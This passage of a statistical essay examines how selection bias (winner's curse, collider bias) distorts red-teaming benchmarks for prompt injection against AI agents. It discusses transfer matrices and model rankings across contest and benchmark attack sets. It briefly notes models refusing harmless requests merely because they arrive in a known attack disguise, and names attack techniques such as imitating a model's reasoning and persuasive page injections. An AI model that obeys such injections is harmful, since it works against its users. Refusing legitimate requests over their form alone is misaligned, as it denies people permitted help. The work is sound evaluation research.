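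*The projack*, a paper on correcting this bias, gives a clear example from psoriasis research. The first study compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 controls. The researchers then tested leading variants, out of about 480,000, on 5,000 new patients and 5,000 new controls. For all ten variants compared, the new odds ratio was closer to 1 (no effect). The largest original odds ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

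*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates from Mendelian randomization* also found that strong effects held up better. The researchers randomly split data from UK Biobank, a large health database, into three equal parts 100 times, each time using one part to search for genetic variants linked to body mass index. Some variants appeared up to five times as strong in the searches that detected them as they did on average across all 100. For variants that had reached a p-value of 10⁻¹³ or lower at least once, the exaggeration was under 25%. Similarly, the success rate of an attack that works 95% of the time can be overstated only slightly, but a single success does not show that an attack is that reliable.

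Geneticists also distinguish selection bias, which comes from applying a threshold, from ranking bias, which is greatest for the highest-ranked variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse in genetic association studies* (2023) credits Dudbridge and Newcombe with this distinction. Compilers who keep the best attacks from a large pool introduce ranking bias. Suppose 100 attacks each succeed half the time, and the compilers run each one five times. There is a 96% chance that at least one attack will succeed all five times and top the list, though it is no better than the rest. The reruns behind b3 removed much of the luck in the original successes, but the scores used for the ranking still included some new luck.

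### Noisy selection in ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in selection had distorted a well-known test of image classifiers. Recht and colleagues had built ImageNet-v2, a second version of the large labelled photograph set ImageNet, to check whether classifiers that did well on the original would do well on new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which was surprising because Recht's team had taken care to make the new images equally easy.

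They measured how easy each image was to label by showing it to about ten paid annotators and recording the share who agreed with its label, called the selection frequency. They then chose new images from the photo site Flickr so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original set. But ten annotators give only a rough measurement, and the Flickr pool contained many worse photographs than ImageNet, whose compilers had already selected for quality. A Flickr image that scored 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a poorer image that had scored too high by chance. As a result, the matched images were harder than their scores indicated.

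Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. One pile has rigged coins that always land heads, and the other has fair coins. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so telling them apart requires new flips rather than more analysis of the existing ones.

Their simplest mathematical model uses beta distributions, which are flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe the true selection frequencies of the two sets of images. The Flickr pool has the distribution Beta(α, β), and the original set has Beta(α + 1, β). If n annotators see each image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched dataset has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. The bias therefore shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.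 With α = β = 2, the intended share is 71% with ten annotators and 91% with 40.

To test this, Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh judgements from 40 annotators per image. In the original measurements, the new images had looked slightly better than the old ones, with average selection frequencies of 73% and 71%. In the fresh measurements, the new images were worse, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Both frequencies rose, probably because the team screened its annotators more strictly, so the team also looked for the bias in the original data. When they used five annotators instead of ten to choose images, the drop in classifier accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

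They then estimated how much of the drop would remain if the two sets had the same true selection frequencies. Using the fresh measurements without correcting for noise reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, reduced it to 4.6. A model that treated each annotator's answer as a random draw with the image's true frequency reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By that last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the selection process.

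An image's selection frequency corresponds to an attack's probability of success, and an annotator's answer corresponds to an attempt. ImageNet-v2 had about ten answers per image and still produced an error of several points, while many red-team datasets rely on a single success. The ImageNet case also shows why a dataset can pass its own quality checks, because checks that reuse the selection measurements will always show that the selection worked. A fair estimate of an attack's strength needs attempts that did not affect whether the attack entered the dataset.

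### Shared weaknesses that look like opposites

Filters also change the apparent relationship between models. Suppose the compilers try each of the 1,000 attacks once on each model and keep those that work on A or B. The expected result is that 8 attacks succeed on both models, 52 only on A, 52 only on B and 888 on neither. The dataset includes only the 112 that succeed on at least one model.

Over all 1,000 attacks, an attack that beats A has a 13.3% chance of beating B, compared with 5.5% for an attack that fails on A. The dataset keeps only attacks that beat at least one model, so every attack in it that failed on A beat B, while only 13.3% of those that beat A also beat B. The covariance between the two success probabilities changes from +0.0044 to about −0.11. (The correlation is exactly −1 because, in this example, the two probabilities add up to 0.8 for every attack that remains.)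 A developer might use this dataset to decide whether B can safely screen the requests that get past A. The dataset would suggest that B is strong where A is weak, but attacks that beat A are more likely than other attacks to beat B.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains that restricting an analysis to one value of a collider can create, hide or reverse an association. Here the collider is inclusion in the dataset, which depends on success on A and success on B. Downey (2022), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, shows the reversal in about 1,400 Americans' scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation between their mathematics and verbal scores fell as the filter became stricter, from +0.73 in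 the full group to about zero among people with a combined score of at least 1200, and −0.33 among the 95 with at least 1320.

Berkson (1946) gave the classic warning about this effect, often called Berkson's bias, in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Some doctors at the time suspected that gallbladder disease contributed to diabetes. *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic* (Kraus, 1954) explains that Berkson compared hospital patients who had diabetes with those who had poor eyesight. The two groups could have different rates of gallbladder disease even if that disease was unrelated to diabetes in the population, because each condition gave people a separate chance of coming to hospital.

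The direction of the bias depends on how the causes of selection combine. Griffith and colleagues give a rule for two traits that are unrelated in the population. The traits will be negatively associated in the sample if having both multiplies the chance of selection by less than the product of their separate effects, positively associated if it multiplies the chance by more, and unrelated if it multiplies the chance by exactly the product. In Downey's simplified hospital example, the sample includes 1% of people with neither diabetes nor gallbladder disease, 5% of those with one condition and 9.75% of those with both. Each condition alone multiplies the chance of selection by 5, but having both multiplies it by only 9.75, which is less than the product of 25. As a result, gallbladder disease affects 5.7% of the diabetics in the sample and 13.4% of the other patients, though the true rate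 is 3% in both groups. A filter that accepts success on either model is an extreme case of the same kind, because a second success doesn't raise an attack's chance of selection.

In real hospital data, selection has biased associations in both directions. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 1979 study by Sackett of respiratory disease and disorders of movement. The odds ratio between them was 1.06 in the general population, or almost no association, but 4.06 among people who had recently been in hospital. In a later study of children in hospital, malaria appeared to protect against salmonella infection when the comparison group had no infection (odds ratio 0.4), but to increase the risk when the comparison group had other bacterial infections (1.9). The sign of a correlation between two models in a filtered dataset can likewise depend on which attacks the compilers left out.

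Griffith and colleagues point out that a distorted association can still help prediction when the new cases have gone through the same selection. For example, a classifier trained on a filtered dataset to predict which model an attack threatens may do well on another dataset with the same filter. It will do worse on the unfiltered attacks that a deployed system receives.

### When the bias disappears

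If inclusion is unrelated to an attack's chance of success, the covariance between w and p is zero and the expected rate is correct. This is the case when a dataset keeps every attack or a random sample of them. The rate on a particular target model is also correct if its success probabilities are uncorrelated with those on the source model, even though the source model's rate is too high. Evaluators can rarely assume this lack of correlation, because attacks transfer through weaknesses that the models share.

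Some comparisons within a biased dataset are sound. Kraus thought that Berkson's warning had made researchers too suspicious of hospital data, and used smoking and lung cancer to explain why. In a hypothetical population, 60% of people smoke, whether or not they have lung cancer. Half of the lung cancer patients are in hospital, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Lung cancer patients are therefore overrepresented 100-fold in the hospital sample, but 60% of both groups still smoke. Because smoking does not itself bring anyone to hospital, the sample creates no false link between smoking and lung cancer.

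A dataset that keeps all successful attacks and a random share of failed ones has too high an overall success rate, but the odds ratio between success and a feature of the attack, such as its language, is still correct. If the share of failures kept is known, reweighting can also correct the overall rate. Neither calculation is possible with successes alone.

The choice of failures also matters. In another of Kraus's examples, 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, compared with 60% of other people. But the comparison group is made up of hospital patients whose diseases are also more common among smokers. About 81% of them smoke, so the association between smoking and lung cancer disappears. Compilers who publish only near misses as their examples of failure risk the same mistake, because near misses probably share many features with successes.

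### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that, for a given attack, success at selection does not change the chance of success later. Contests break this assumption. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make attacks appear to transfer more readily than they would without adaptation. The set of later attacks therefore depends partly on which earlier ones succeeded. Participants also retried attacks, so the chance that an attack entered the dataset depended on how long participants kept trying as well as on the attack's strength.

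Shared conditions are another cause. If compilers test two models on the same day with the same faulty safety instructions, an attack may succeed on both because of the fault. Let c be the covariance between the two outcomes for a single attack. The expected rate on the target model, measured under those shared conditions, becomes

mₜ + [Cov(pₛ, pₜ) + E(c)] / mₛ.

The extra term disappears if the evaluator reruns the attacks later under unrelated conditions. Engstrom and colleagues had a similar problem with annotators, some of whom accept more images than others regardless of what the images show. Their model did not account for this variation, and they suspect it explains some of the remaining drop.

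A judge's consistent mistakes are harder to detect because they recur when the attacks are rerun. Suppose that 17 of the 850 useless attacks always produce a response that the judge wrongly counts as a success, on both models. These are 1.7% of all attacks, but after filtering on A they are 17 out of 77, or 22% of the dataset. On rerun, the measured success rates with the same judge are 74.0% for A and 32.5% for B, but with an accurate judge they would be 51.9% and 10.4%. The 17 attacks look like the best ones because the judge counts them as successes every time on both models. To find them, an evaluator has to check the responses with a different judge or read them.

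## What happens when the attacks are run on other models

A success filter distorts a model's measured rate by an amount that depends on how much the model shares the source models' weaknesses, and only an experiment can establish that amount. Dziemian and colleagues ran such an experiment with the Arena benchmark, a set of 2,679 successful attacks sampled from their contest. They sent each attack once to all 13 contest models and to two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Four of these models cannot process images, so the team tested them on only the 2,449 attacks without screenshots.

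### Rates before and after filtering

Across all attempts in the contest, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the benchmark, it ranged from 2.5% for Opus to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Opus's rate rose fivefold, Gemini's rose about fivefold to 45%, and the rate for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, rose just over sixfold, from 4.8% to 30%.

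Much of the ranking held, with the Claude models still the most robust, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models. The order changed among the vulnerable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a large margin, but on the benchmark it did better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%), so it was no longer the easiest to attack.

The mix of attacks explains part of this change. In the contest, Gemini's ASR was 16.2% in computer-use scenarios, where an agent operates a website through screenshots and mouse clicks, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where agents call tools through text. Computer use accounts for 230 of the 2,679 benchmark attacks, or less than 9%, but its share of contest attempts was about twice as high, judging by the width of the published confidence intervals. The benchmark therefore gives less weight to the setting where Gemini was weakest.

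Dziemian and colleagues did not remove a model's own attacks from its score, which matters most for the robust models. Opus's 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks kept for Opus worked on it again, accounting for at least 22 of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be between 0.9% and 1.7%. Removing the 276 attacks kept for Qwen3 VL would lower its rate by at most about five points, from 53% to 48%.

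Including a model's own attacks can also make a real difference look smaller. Kimi K2 had an attack success rate of 30% with extended reasoning and 35% without it. The benchmark includes 211 attacks kept for the reasoning version and none for the other, which probably raised the reasoning version's rate. The benefit of reasoning may therefore be larger than five percentage points.

The ranking of attack types changed too. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was the most successful type in the contest, but on the benchmark its ASR was 27%, behind three other types at around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues advise caution here, because attacks on the less robust models make up most of the benchmark.

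### The Arena transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each source model and one column for each target model, and each cell gives the share of the source model's attacks that work on the target. In the Arena matrix, the rates depend heavily on how robust the source model is.

| Source model | Attacks kept | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% on rerun | 44–81% |
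| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

None of the 276 attacks kept for Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. At Opus's contest rate of 0.5%, that many attacks would produce one or two successes on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Filtering on Qwen therefore had no detectable effect on the rate for Opus, although the same attacks often worked on weaker models. A pooled corpus of attacks on weak models would show that Opus is robust, but not where it is vulnerable.

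The success rates of 44–81% for the Opus attacks are based on only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The attacks also cover few scenarios, because participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 in the main part of the contest. If attacks within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the true uncertainty is greater.

Models from the same developer share weaknesses. The attacks kept for Opus and Sonnet make up 7% of the benchmark, but they caused more than half of the successes against Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar pattern in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where attacks transferred well between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Removing a model's own attacks from its score may therefore leave a good deal of bias if attacks on a sibling model remain.

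The diagonal of the matrix gives the results of rerunning attacks on their source models. The Claude and GPT models had rerun success rates of at least 50%, similar to those of much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. For Opus, filtering therefore raised the ASR from 0.5% to at least 50%. A rerun success rate of 50% could mean that half the attacks always work, or that every attack works half the time. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and they recommend repeated runs because a single run may be unreliable.

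### The same asymmetry in two other benchmarks

The Agent Red Teaming matrix has a similar asymmetry. Attacks that succeeded on robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of source models whose attacks transferred well. o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to attacks that had succeeded on other models. The highest success rates were on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same model.

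Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found the asymmetry in a more controlled setting. They gave agents ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each page contained persuasive text with a button or link, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. They combined seven principles of persuasion with five ways of manipulating language models to make 35 templates, then applied each one to 18 tasks. They ran all 630 resulting injections on six models.

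Attack success rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other five models at an average rate of 82.5%, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred at 39.1%. The averages cover different targets, since the first includes DeepSeek-R1, the easiest model to attack, and the second includes GPT-5, the hardest. The gap remains large on the four targets they share, where the averages are 81% and 42%.

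Some of this asymmetry is pure arithmetic. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of injections that work on models A and B, and n_AB the number that work on both. The transfer rate is n_AB/n_A from A to B and n_AB/n_B from B to A. Dividing the first by the second gives

(transfer rate from A to B) / (transfer rate from B to A) = n_B / n_A.

When researchers run the same attacks on every model, the transfer rate from a robust model to a weak one must be higher than the rate in the opposite direction, as long as at least one attack works on both. In TRAP, 80 injections worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1 and 71 worked on both. The transfer rate was therefore 89% (71/80) from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26% (71/273) from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.

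Seventy-one injections worked on both models, out of a possible maximum of 80. If success on one model had been unrelated to success on the other, about 35 would have worked on both. Korgul and colleagues describe the injections that worked on the strongest model as approximately a subset of those that worked on weaker ones, which is accurate for these two models.

### Why attacks on robust models work elsewhere

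Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies that fail on better-defended ones. They also warn about attacks being copied between models, which could be an alternative explanation. If people tried an attack on Opus only after it had beaten several weaker models, the attacks kept for Opus would work on many models because of the order in which people tried them.

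TRAP shows that the asymmetry can arise even when nobody adapts a successful attack on one model for use on another. Korgul and colleagues prepared the injections in advance and ran the same ones on every model, and those that succeeded against GPT-5 still transferred widely.

Comparing several source models on a single target avoids the arithmetic effect. Of all 630 injections, 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1. The rate was 76% or 77% for injections that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B or Llama 4 Maverick. It rose to 84% for those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 89% for those that had worked on GPT-5. Attacks that worked on the best-defended models were therefore more effective than other successful attacks, even on a weak target.

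An attack that transfers well need not owe its strength to overcoming safety training, as the results for Llama 4 Maverick show. Its attack success rate was only 17%, but it also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many attacks probably failed on Llama because it was a poor agent. Even so, the injections that worked on it transferred at an average rate of 70%, slightly above the 69% for those that worked on Claude. When attacks rarely succeed on a model, whatever the reason, the few that do may work well on other models.

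Easy scenarios could produce the same pattern. The attacks kept for Opus come only from scenarios in which someone beat it, and other models are probably easier to beat in those scenarios too. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they faced in the main part of the contest, so the attacks kept for them also come from harder scenarios. The setting had a large effect in TRAP too. In a test on the LinkedIn copy with three open models, injections succeeded 52% of the time in the "About" section of a profile but only 4% of the time in a random post. To separate the strength of an attack from the ease of its setting, researchers would need to compare transfer rates within a single scenario.

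Copying may still have increased transfer in the contests. Besides the large family of near-identical attacks by one participant, Dziemian and colleagues found four smaller groups, three of which also came from one person each. The five groups contain 117 attacks, a small part of the total, and each group covers five to nine models. But the team counted only groups that covered at least three scenarios, so they would have missed an attack that someone reused on many models in one scenario. That kind of copying would affect the matrix most directly.

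The late arrival of o3 in the Agent Red Teaming challenge also fits the copying explanation, because many of the attacks kept for o3 may already have worked on other models. Researchers cannot separate this effect from o3's robustness using the matrix alone. With a record of the order of attempts, they could do so by restricting each row to attacks that participants had first tried on the source model.

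On present evidence, selection of strong attacks and easy scenarios is enough to explain the direction of the asymmetry. How much copying added in the two contests is unknown. A general weakness in following instructions may also exist, but high transfer rates from robust models are weak evidence for it, because other explanations predict them too.

### Rankings after filtering on one model

The TRAP results also show how filtering affects a ranking of models, because every model's ASR on the full set of 630 injections is known. The table compares these rates with the ASRs on the injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 and on those that worked on GPT-5.

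| Target model | All 630 injections | The 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1 | The 80 that worked on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.7% | 26.0% | 100% by selection |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.5% | 29.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.3% | 39.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.1% | 47.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 53.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3% | 100% by selection | 88.8% |

Filtering on DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubles the rates of the other five models and does not change their order. Filtering on GPT-5 makes Claude Sonnet 3.7 look about as vulnerable as DeepSeek-R1 (they differ by a single injection, 72 against 71), although Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate on the full set is less than half of DeepSeek-R1's. Filtering on Llama 4 Maverick has a similar effect. Filtering on any of the other three models does not change the order of the rest.

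One likely reason is that GPT-5 and Claude fail in similar ways. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button, although the full benchmark alternated between buttons and links across tasks. Buttons also accounted for 88% of the successful injections on Claude, compared with 70% on DeepSeek-R1. Keeping only the injections that worked on GPT-5 therefore left mostly button attacks, to which Claude is especially vulnerable. Leaving GPT-5 out of the ranking would not have corrected Claude's position.

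Phang, Chen and colleagues had already found unstable rankings in tests of language understanding (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). They used four datasets and 18 language models that predate ChatGPT. In two of the datasets, a model classifies how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Keeping the questions that are difficult for a model is equivalent to keeping attacks that succeed.

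For each filtering model, the team trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. They removed the questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated this until few easy questions were left. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. The versions they tested were trained separately from those used for filtering, so the two shared only an original pretrained model.

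Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the team filtered the questions with a version of that model. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. The ranking also depended on which model was used for filtering, even when the team ignored the cases in which a model faced its own filter. Developers often build new models from older ones, so a red-team dataset filtered on one model may also put its close relatives at a disadvantage.

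Phang and colleagues note that some of the instability could be noise. On MNLI, one of the two sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of questions. After filtering with the strongest model, scores on both sentence datasets were between about 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking. On the multiple-choice datasets, where scores remained well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise does not explain why models consistently fell in the ranking when they were used as the filter, since noise would also have moved some of them up.

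The filter also kept questions that people disagreed about. Five annotators had labelled each question in the two sentence datasets, and filtering with stronger models left questions on which they agreed less. Some of these questions may have had wrong or ambiguous answers, which would have the same effect as a judge's mistakes in a red-team dataset.

Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model, which resembles red teaming more closely. In two of the three rounds of the ANLI dataset, the target model was based on RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large later scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored close to chance. Phang and colleagues had only a few such datasets, so they treat this result as less conclusive than their filtering experiments. They suggest filtering with a varied group of models to reduce the disadvantage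 to any one of them.

### Rankings after filtering on several models

The TRAP results support this suggestion. If an evaluator merges the injections that worked on each of the six models, counting each injection once for every model it worked on, the models rank the same as on the full set. The ranking also stays the same if the evaluator leaves out each model's own injections. But merging distorts the gaps between models. DeepSeek-R1's ASR is 3.4 times GPT-5's on the full set, but only twice as high on the merged set (85% against 43%).

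Bazinska and colleagues tested how much the ranking in their b3 benchmark depended on the choice of attacks. They compared the original set of 210 attacks with four alternatives:

- a larger set, with 21 attacks for each level and application instead of seven
- a set of 210 with one attack from each of the seven source models at every level and application
- the original set, but with each source model's score leaving out attacks that players had developed on it
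- a weaker set, for which the team first discarded every attack that had scored above 0.75 on any source model.

Most of the ranking stayed the same under these changes, and leaving out each model's own attacks had no effect on it. Bazinska and colleagues found that attack quality mattered most among the choices they tested.

Two further tests changed the ranking more. In the first, the team created ten new scenarios with similar routes of attack but different goals, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the players' attacks to fit them. The resulting ranking had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.75 with the original, on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. In the second, GPT-4.1 adapted the rewritten attacks back to the original scenarios. The correlation was only 0.57, even though only the attacks differed from the original benchmark.

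Bazinska and colleagues report that about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75, and about 90% would have one below 0.57. These percentages match those expected for a ranking of seven models. With all 34 models in b3, fewer than one in a thousand random rankings would reach 0.57. The tests therefore probably covered only seven models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.57 is weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

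The test that left out each model's own attacks could change the scores of only seven models, because the other 27 had no attacks of their own in the benchmark. It also did not undo the selection, because the team had chosen all 210 attacks for their average score on the seven source models. Even an attack developed on GPT-4o had been selected partly for its success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bazinska and colleagues also found that the source models and the others had similar average scores. That is reassuring, but the two groups contain models of different ages from different developers, so the similar averages could conceal some bias against the source models.

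The results of Phang and colleagues are compatible with those of Bazinska and colleagues because the two teams used different designs. When one model filters the items, its particular weaknesses determine which ones remain. b3 averaged each attack's score over seven source models, so an attack usually had to work on several of them to be selected.

The scores in b3 are also more spread out than those on the sentence datasets. With reasoning enabled, for example, Grok 4 had a vulnerability score of 0.20 and Qwen3-32B had 0.59, so a small change in the attacks would not reverse their order. In Phang and colleagues' study, 18 models scored within about ten percentage points of each other. Rankings are more likely to stay the same after filtering if the attacks are selected using several models and the models' scores on the remaining attacks are still far apart.

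### Selecting on some models and testing on others

Using separate models for selection and testing removes the advantage or disadvantage a model has when it faces attacks selected using that same model. *Jailbreak Distillation* describes a benchmark built this way. The team used four small open models for development: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They applied four existing attack methods to 200 harmful goals to create a pool of single-message prompts, then selected 500 and tested them on ten other models.

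Prompts chosen at random from the pool had an average ASR of 53.1% on the ten test models. When the team instead chose the prompts that had worked on the most development models, the average rose to 81.8%, even though the test models had played no part in the selection. In similar tests with multi-message attacks, ASR rose from 46.0% to 77.5%.

The stronger filter also made models harder to tell apart. With randomly chosen prompts, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 39 of the 45 pairs of test models. With the prompts that had worked on the most development models, that number fell to 32, because most of these prompts succeeded on most models. Choosing prompts goal by goal may be better for ranking models, since it separated 38 pairs and covered every harmful goal, though it gave a lower ASR of 73.3%.

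The team then checked whether the benchmark was biased against relatives of the development models. They rebuilt it without the two Llama models and retested Llama 3.1 70B. Its ASR changed from 93.8% to 93.6%, and its rank stayed at sixth. When they left out Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B's ASR fell from 90.2% to 88.6%, and its rank moved from fifth to fourth. These changes are much smaller than the falls Phang and colleagues found, probably because several development models still influenced the selection.

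The ranking as a whole was stable too. The team changed the size of the benchmark, left out one model family at a time, and built a new version without any of the original prompts. Each version reversed the order of one to four of the 45 pairs, giving a Kendall rank correlation between 0.82 and 0.96. But every version used prompts selected for success, so they could all share the same bias. A ranking based on the random selection would be a more useful comparison. It would still be imperfect, because the attack methods had created the whole pool using the development models.

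## Old attacks on newer models

A red-team dataset stays the same after its release, but people keep testing newer models on it. A low attack success rate on an old dataset can mean that a newer model is harder to attack in general, that its developer trained it on those attacks, or that the attacks relied on a quirk of older models. Only in the first case will the model also resist new attacks.

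### Why old attacks stop working

Developers can easily obtain old attacks. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can raise scores without improving robustness by training on public prompts and optimising against public judges. They kept their own attacks private partly for this reason, although the 264 requests behind them come from a public practice set. Private attacks can reach developers too. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating lab the Arena attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help the labs improve robustness. This is a sensible use of the attacks, but nobody can then assume that they are new to those labs' models.

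Some attacks fail on newer models for reasons other than improved robustness. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that text imitating a model's reasoning may transfer less well because models expect different formats. A developer who changes the format could therefore disable such an attack without making the model more robust, and an attacker could restore it by copying the new format. Better capabilities can also make an old attack more effective. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs because they could not follow complicated attack instructions, which a more capable successor might be able to follow.

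Selection alone can also make a newer model look more robust. In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable models, filtering on A left A's rate 53 points above B's. If A were last year's model and B its replacement, B would look like a large improvement even if it had not been trained on the attacks.

Attackers' habits change as well. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing attacks, to simulate which prompts users would have chosen on each day of 2023. The dominant prompts changed over the year. The simulation isn't a record of real use, but it suggests that a dataset can stop resembling current attacks within months.

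### GPT-5.6 and the contest attacks

OpenAI compared old and fresh attacks in the same scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, that the company trained by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn by competing. The attacker earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and completing their original task. GPT-Red can test drafts on its target and revise them before submitting a final attack. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time.

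GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the set from the 2025 Arena contest. The grader recorded one success, but a human check found this was a mistake. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% succeeded, a rate that had fallen steadily since GPT-5.3. Wallace and colleagues point out that real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the test left out the protections that surround a deployed model.

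The difference between zero and 4% reflects the change of attacker as well as any familiarity with the old attacks. GPT-Red had already done better than the human contestants against GPT-5.1 in these scenarios, so some of its success against GPT-5.6 must come from greater skill. A new human contest against GPT-5.6 would be a fairer comparison.

Wallace and colleagues say they kept the contest attacks out of training, but a model can learn to resist a technique from other examples of it. GPT-Red, for example, also discovered the contest's most successful technique, imitating the model's reasoning. In a separate test of direct injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is a real improvement against a technique that people use, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to techniques that GPT-Red never found. Another attacker with the same access might also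 succeed more than 4% of the time.

The team also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT versions that GPT-Red had not trained against. These attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Models released before GPT-Red, including later ones, could not have trained on its attacks, so the replay is better evidence of real progress than the perfect score on the contest attacks. Training may still have exposed the later models to similar attacks, because OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2. The ratio also leaves the size of the improvement unclear, since a fall from 4% to 2% and one from 80% to 40% both halve the rate.

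### Refusing the form of an attack

A model may also learn to refuse anything that looks like a known attack. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the five largest models gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones, even though disguising the requests raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the disguise and refused whatever it contained. They also consider real robustness, errors by the judge and failure to understand the disguised request. Putting harmless requests in the same disguises would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that answers a harmless request when it is plain but refuses it when disguised is reacting to the disguise. This reaction protects the model against that disguise, but it also blocks some legitimate requests, and an attacker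 can switch to a different disguise.

### Training on the weaker half

For one test of GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times on a defender model and ranked them by average success. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out all agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each general type of task, such as web search. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. Some of the recorded failures may be labelling errors.

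The split prevents GPT-5.6 from passing by memorising the test attacks, and a model that had learned to block only weak attacks would do badly. It offers less protection against familiarity with GPT-Red's style, because GPT-Red wrote both halves and a strong attack may be a variation on a weak one. The held-out datasets and coding tasks are better tests of whether the training generalises to new situations, though GPT-Red is still the attacker.

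Splitting attacks by strength also introduces the winner's curse. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success on the defender, and the team runs each one four times. The half with the higher scores will average about 69% and the other half 31%, though all the attacks are equally strong. On a rerun, both halves will average 50%. Comparing the stronger half's original score with its rerun score would therefore show an apparent improvement of 19 points in an unchanged model. Comparing two models on fresh runs avoids this error.

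Some attacks are stronger than others, so the stronger half, which is held out for testing, also contains those best suited to the defender's weaknesses. If GPT-5.6 shares those weaknesses, it will fail more often on this half than on GPT-Red's attacks as a whole. This makes the test cautious, but it complicates the comparison between training and test results. If a model resisted 95% of the training attacks and 80% of the test attacks, the difference could come from memorisation or from the greater strength of the test attacks. Holding out a random sample of the weaker attacks as well would separate the two effects.

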